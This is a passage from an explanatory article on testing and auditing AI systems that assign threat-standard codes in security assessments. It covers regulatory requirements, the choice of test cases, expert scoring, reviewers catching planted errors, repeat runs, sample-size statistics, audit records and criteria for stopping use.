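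The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate an attack's feasibility, so a recorded rating means little without the method behind it. In one of the standard's example methods, analysts add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. More points mean a less feasible attack. Suppose a hardware attack scores 12 points for the car's owner, who has unlimited access, which makes its feasibility high. For a stranger, who would have to remove the part and put it back unnoticed, the same attack scores 10 more points for opportunity, and the total of 22 makes its feasibility low. Both ratings are correct, but an auditor who sees only "low" can't tell which attacker the analyst assumed.

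Car makers must also consider the threats and vulnerabilities listed in UN Regulation No. 155, including debugging ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys. A list of findings from either kind of model can't show that every item was considered, so the organisation would need to record an answer for each one.

American intelligence agencies have the strictest rules on sources. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to describe what affects the sources' quality and credibility. ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for presenting that information. It applies to the kinds of report that each agency designates, according to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*. Pangea Research also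 describes a further standard, ICS 206-01, which covers how analysts cite open sources and document their use of AI tools.

These directives don't bind private companies, but their wording sets a useful standard. A fine-tuned model that returns only codes can't meet it alone, even if software attaches citations afterwards. To meet the standard, an analyst would have to find the sources and form a judgement from them. RAG meets it only if the cited entries affected the judgement.

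The most cautious advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. The advice is about physical safety and applies equally to RAG and fine-tuning. It would cover a model whose rating alone determined whether a dam's control system stayed online, but not one that suggests V7 to an analyst.

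The voluntary guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached those outputs. But the agencies concede that nobody yet knows whether current explanation tools are good enough for these environments.

| | Source for each judgement? | Explanation? | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | No | Enough information to interpret the output | Automatic event logs |
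| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Yes, for risks that a company shares or retains on assumptions | The written rationale |
| US intelligence directives | Yes | The methods behind the judgement | Sources in the finished report |
| Operational technology guidance | No | Recommended | Recommended, with timestamps |

An organisation could satisfy most of these rules with a complete log of unsupported judgements, so it needs a test of its own.

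### Fix the versions and choose the cases

Before the test, the organisation should freeze everything that could change an answer: the model, its settings, the prompt template and the knowledge base, plus the retriever and index for RAG. It should also write down its pass marks, because once the results are in, it will be tempted to set them just below the system's scores.

The test cases should resemble the systems that the organisation expects to assess, and none of them should come from the fine-tuning data. They should include four kinds of case:

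| Case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A risk in the standard | An application that nobody tested | V7 |
| No risk | A similar application with documented tests and sound access control | No finding |
| A risk missing from the standard | A chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Report that no entry fits |
| A missing fact | A description that doesn't mention testing | Ask for the test records |

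The chatbot is a realistic example for a standard from 1995. A model that must always return a code might force the problem into V8, and the result would look properly sourced. The set should also contain the cases that are likely to be hardest for each method. For fine-tuning, these are entries that no past assessment used, and for RAG, entries such as M4, whose wording may have little in common with the scenario.

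A test that leaves out safe systems can give a useless program a perfect score. Suppose all 100 systems in a test have a real risk, and a program prints "risk" every time. If the test scores only whether the program reports a risk, its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all perfect. With 100 safe systems added, its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 50%, the same as guessing. In the Italian study, GPT-3.5 with RAG also reported a risk every time, and only the safe scenarios exposed the problem.

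The mix of cases affects precision too. Suppose a model catches 95% of real risks and clears 90% of safe systems. In a test with 100 of each, it gives 95 correct warnings and ten false ones, for a precision of 0.90. If only 100 of the next 1,000 systems have a risk, the same model gives 95 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so precision falls to 0.51 and nearly half of its warnings are wrong. CISA therefore advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. The organisation should estimate how common real risks are in its own work and use that rate to recalculate precision.

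### Score the answers

At least three experts should assess each test system separately, using its description and the standard, without seeing the model's answer. They should then settle their differences and record any case where more than one answer is defensible. If the model reports a finding they missed, they should judge it in a mixed list of findings from people and models, all in the same format so that length and polish don't reveal which ones a model wrote.

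Experts can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose two experts each assign V7 to 10% of systems and give the same answer for 90% of them. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 82%, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, the experts disagree so often about V7 that a model's accuracy on it would mean little. The organisation should first agree on what the entry covers.

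The panel should score the threat, the vulnerability, the link between them and the rating separately, because a single mark for "M4 through V7" would not show which part was wrong.

The organisation can next measure support, using citation recall and citation precision. Scorers should read the entries in an official copy of the standard, not in the index. They can score a fine-tuned model the same way if software attaches the entry for each code, but a good score wouldn't show that the model applied the entries.

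For RAG, the edit test checks whether the entries affected the judgements. It should include edits that create a finding as well as edits that remove one. For example, the organisation could take an application that its own programmers had tested and rewrite V7 to require independent tests. The model should now report V7. A model that dropped any finding whose entry looked odd could pass the removal edits but would fail this edit.

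### Plant errors for the reviewers

The organisation should then insert wrong findings into ordinary batches and count how many its reviewers catch. The model's mistakes from the accuracy test are the best source, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The planted errors should include V8 in place of V7, genuine quotations that are too weak to support the finding, ratings for the wrong attacker, and assessments with a correct finding deleted.

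Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since a reviewer who quickly finds several will look much harder than usual. A colleague has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before anyone acts on the assessment.

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%, which is wide but precise enough to reveal a serious weakness overall. Reviewers may still be weak on one type of error, so the organisation should also score each type separately. If they caught 45 of 50 wrong findings but only three of ten deletions, they check what the model wrote well but often miss what it left out. The organisation should also count the correct findings they rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every wrong finding.

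The organisation can also show a random half of the reviewers the cited entries and the other half only the codes, to test whether source links help its own staff.

### Repeat the runs

To test reproducibility, the organisation should run a sample of cases at least ten times with nothing changed, then compare the findings one by one.

The organisation should report how often each finding appears, with special attention to severe threats, because comparing whole assessments would make most systems look worse than they are. Suppose each of ten findings appears independently in 90% of runs. Two runs will match on any one finding 82% of the time, but on all ten only 14% of the time, because $0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$. Ten runs can still miss a rare change. If a model omits M4 in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that M4 will appear in all ten.

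### How many cases are enough?

The earlier calculation for the 58 Italian scenarios works for any number of independent cases. If a model passes all $n$ of them, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. To bring it down to 1%, the model has to pass about 300 cases without a failure. Even one or two failures raise the number considerably:

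| Failures | Upper bound with 100 cases | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 628 |

The test cases must be ones in which the failure could occur. To bound the rate of missed threats at 1%, an organisation needs about 300 systems that have a threat, plus the safe systems. The same assurance about V7 alone requires about 300 systems with V7, which few archives could supply. Experts can write extra scenarios, but these may be tidier than real ones.

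Several findings from one system also count for less than the same number from different systems, because a model that misreads a system's description may get all of its findings wrong. Suppose 300 findings come from 30 systems, with ten findings each and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same system. They contain about as much information as $300 / (1 + 9 \times 0.3) \approx 81$ independent findings. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.6% instead of 1%.

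An organisation comparing RAG with fine-tuning should give both systems the same cases and look at where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 300 cases, RAG alone is right in 20 and the fine-tuned model alone is right in 10. RAG's accuracy is then 3.3 percentage points higher. But if the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time, so the organisation shouldn't choose on accuracy alone.

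### Keep a record of each judgement

The AI Act doesn't specify exactly what data to log, as the appliedAI Institute points out in its guidance on record-keeping. It suggests giving each dataset and each run a unique identifier. For one finding, such as V7 for the log-in application, a full record would contain:

| Field | RAG | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Identifier, date and time | The same |
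| Case | Exact scenario and the documents behind it | The same |
| Model | Exact version, settings and random seed | The same, plus the base model and training set identifier |
| Standard | Version and fingerprint of the index | Versions behind the training answers, and the version the reviewer used |
| Search | Original and rewritten queries, entries in order, scores, and the next few entries below the cut-off | None |
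| Prompt and output | Full text, including any stated reasoning | The same |
| Evidence | Text of the cited entry and the matching line of the scenario | The entry the reviewer looked up and the matching line of the scenario |
| Rating | Method, points and assumed attacker | The same |
| Automatic checks | Each rule and its result | The same |
| Review | Reviewer's name, first opinion, sources opened, decision and reason | The same |
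| Test record | Results for this exact version | The same |

The entries ranked below the cut-off take little space to store and can reveal an omission. If M4 ranked fourth and the model received only three entries, an auditor can see why the finding is missing. If the reviewer writes down an opinion before seeing the model's answer, the auditor can also check whether the answer changed the reviewer's mind.

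For the fine-tuned model, a human reviewer has to fill in the evidence field. If the reviewer leaves it blank, the record shows which model produced V7 and who approved it, but contains nothing that counts as a reason under the standard. The organisation should therefore keep the record open until the reviewer completes the field.

The organisation can test its records by giving 20 of them to an auditor who took no part in the work. Without help from the original team, the auditor should be able to find the right version of each entry, explain why it applies and identify who made the decision.

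### Which results should stop the system?

For safety-critical decisions, some results should block use until the organisation has fixed the cause and repeated the test. Others can be managed if a person checks the affected findings more closely.

| Test | Block use if | Review more closely if |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | Balanced accuracy is no better than guessing | False alarms cluster around one entry |
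| Missed threats | The rate that remains after review could exceed the organisation's limit | Misses are confined to one type of system |
| Support | Invented entries or quotations get past the automatic checks | A genuine citation supports only part of a finding |
| Edit test | Editing the cited entry has no more effect than editing an unrelated one | Some judgements don't follow the edit |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve severe errors more often than the limit allows | Reviewers reject many correct findings |
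| Repeat runs | Severe threats come and go without anyone noticing | Minor findings or ratings change |
| Audit record | Nobody can recover the model version or the text of the entry | The reviewer's reason is too brief |

The limit for missed threats has to cover the model and the reviewers together. Suppose the model assesses 300 systems, each with one threat, and misses 12 of the threats. If reviewers notice 30% of those omissions, about 2.8% of the threats are still missed. If the limit is 1%, the organisation can't use this process, however good the citations are. It could ask reviewers to analyse each system before they see the model's answer, then test again, because the new process might meet the limit with the same model.

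An organisation can't run the edit test on a fine-tuned model's entries without retraining the model. It can still use the model for suggestions, but the model's answer shouldn't be its only evidence that the standard was applied. A reviewer has to establish that from the text. The planted errors should include codes that sound right but don't fit.

The organisation also needs a way to keep working when the system fails. CISA recommends thresholds below which operators return to systems without AI. For threat assessments, that means keeping enough analysts who can do the work by hand and giving them regular practice. The organisation should repeat the affected tests whenever the model, the retriever or the standard changes, and run the full test again after retraining.
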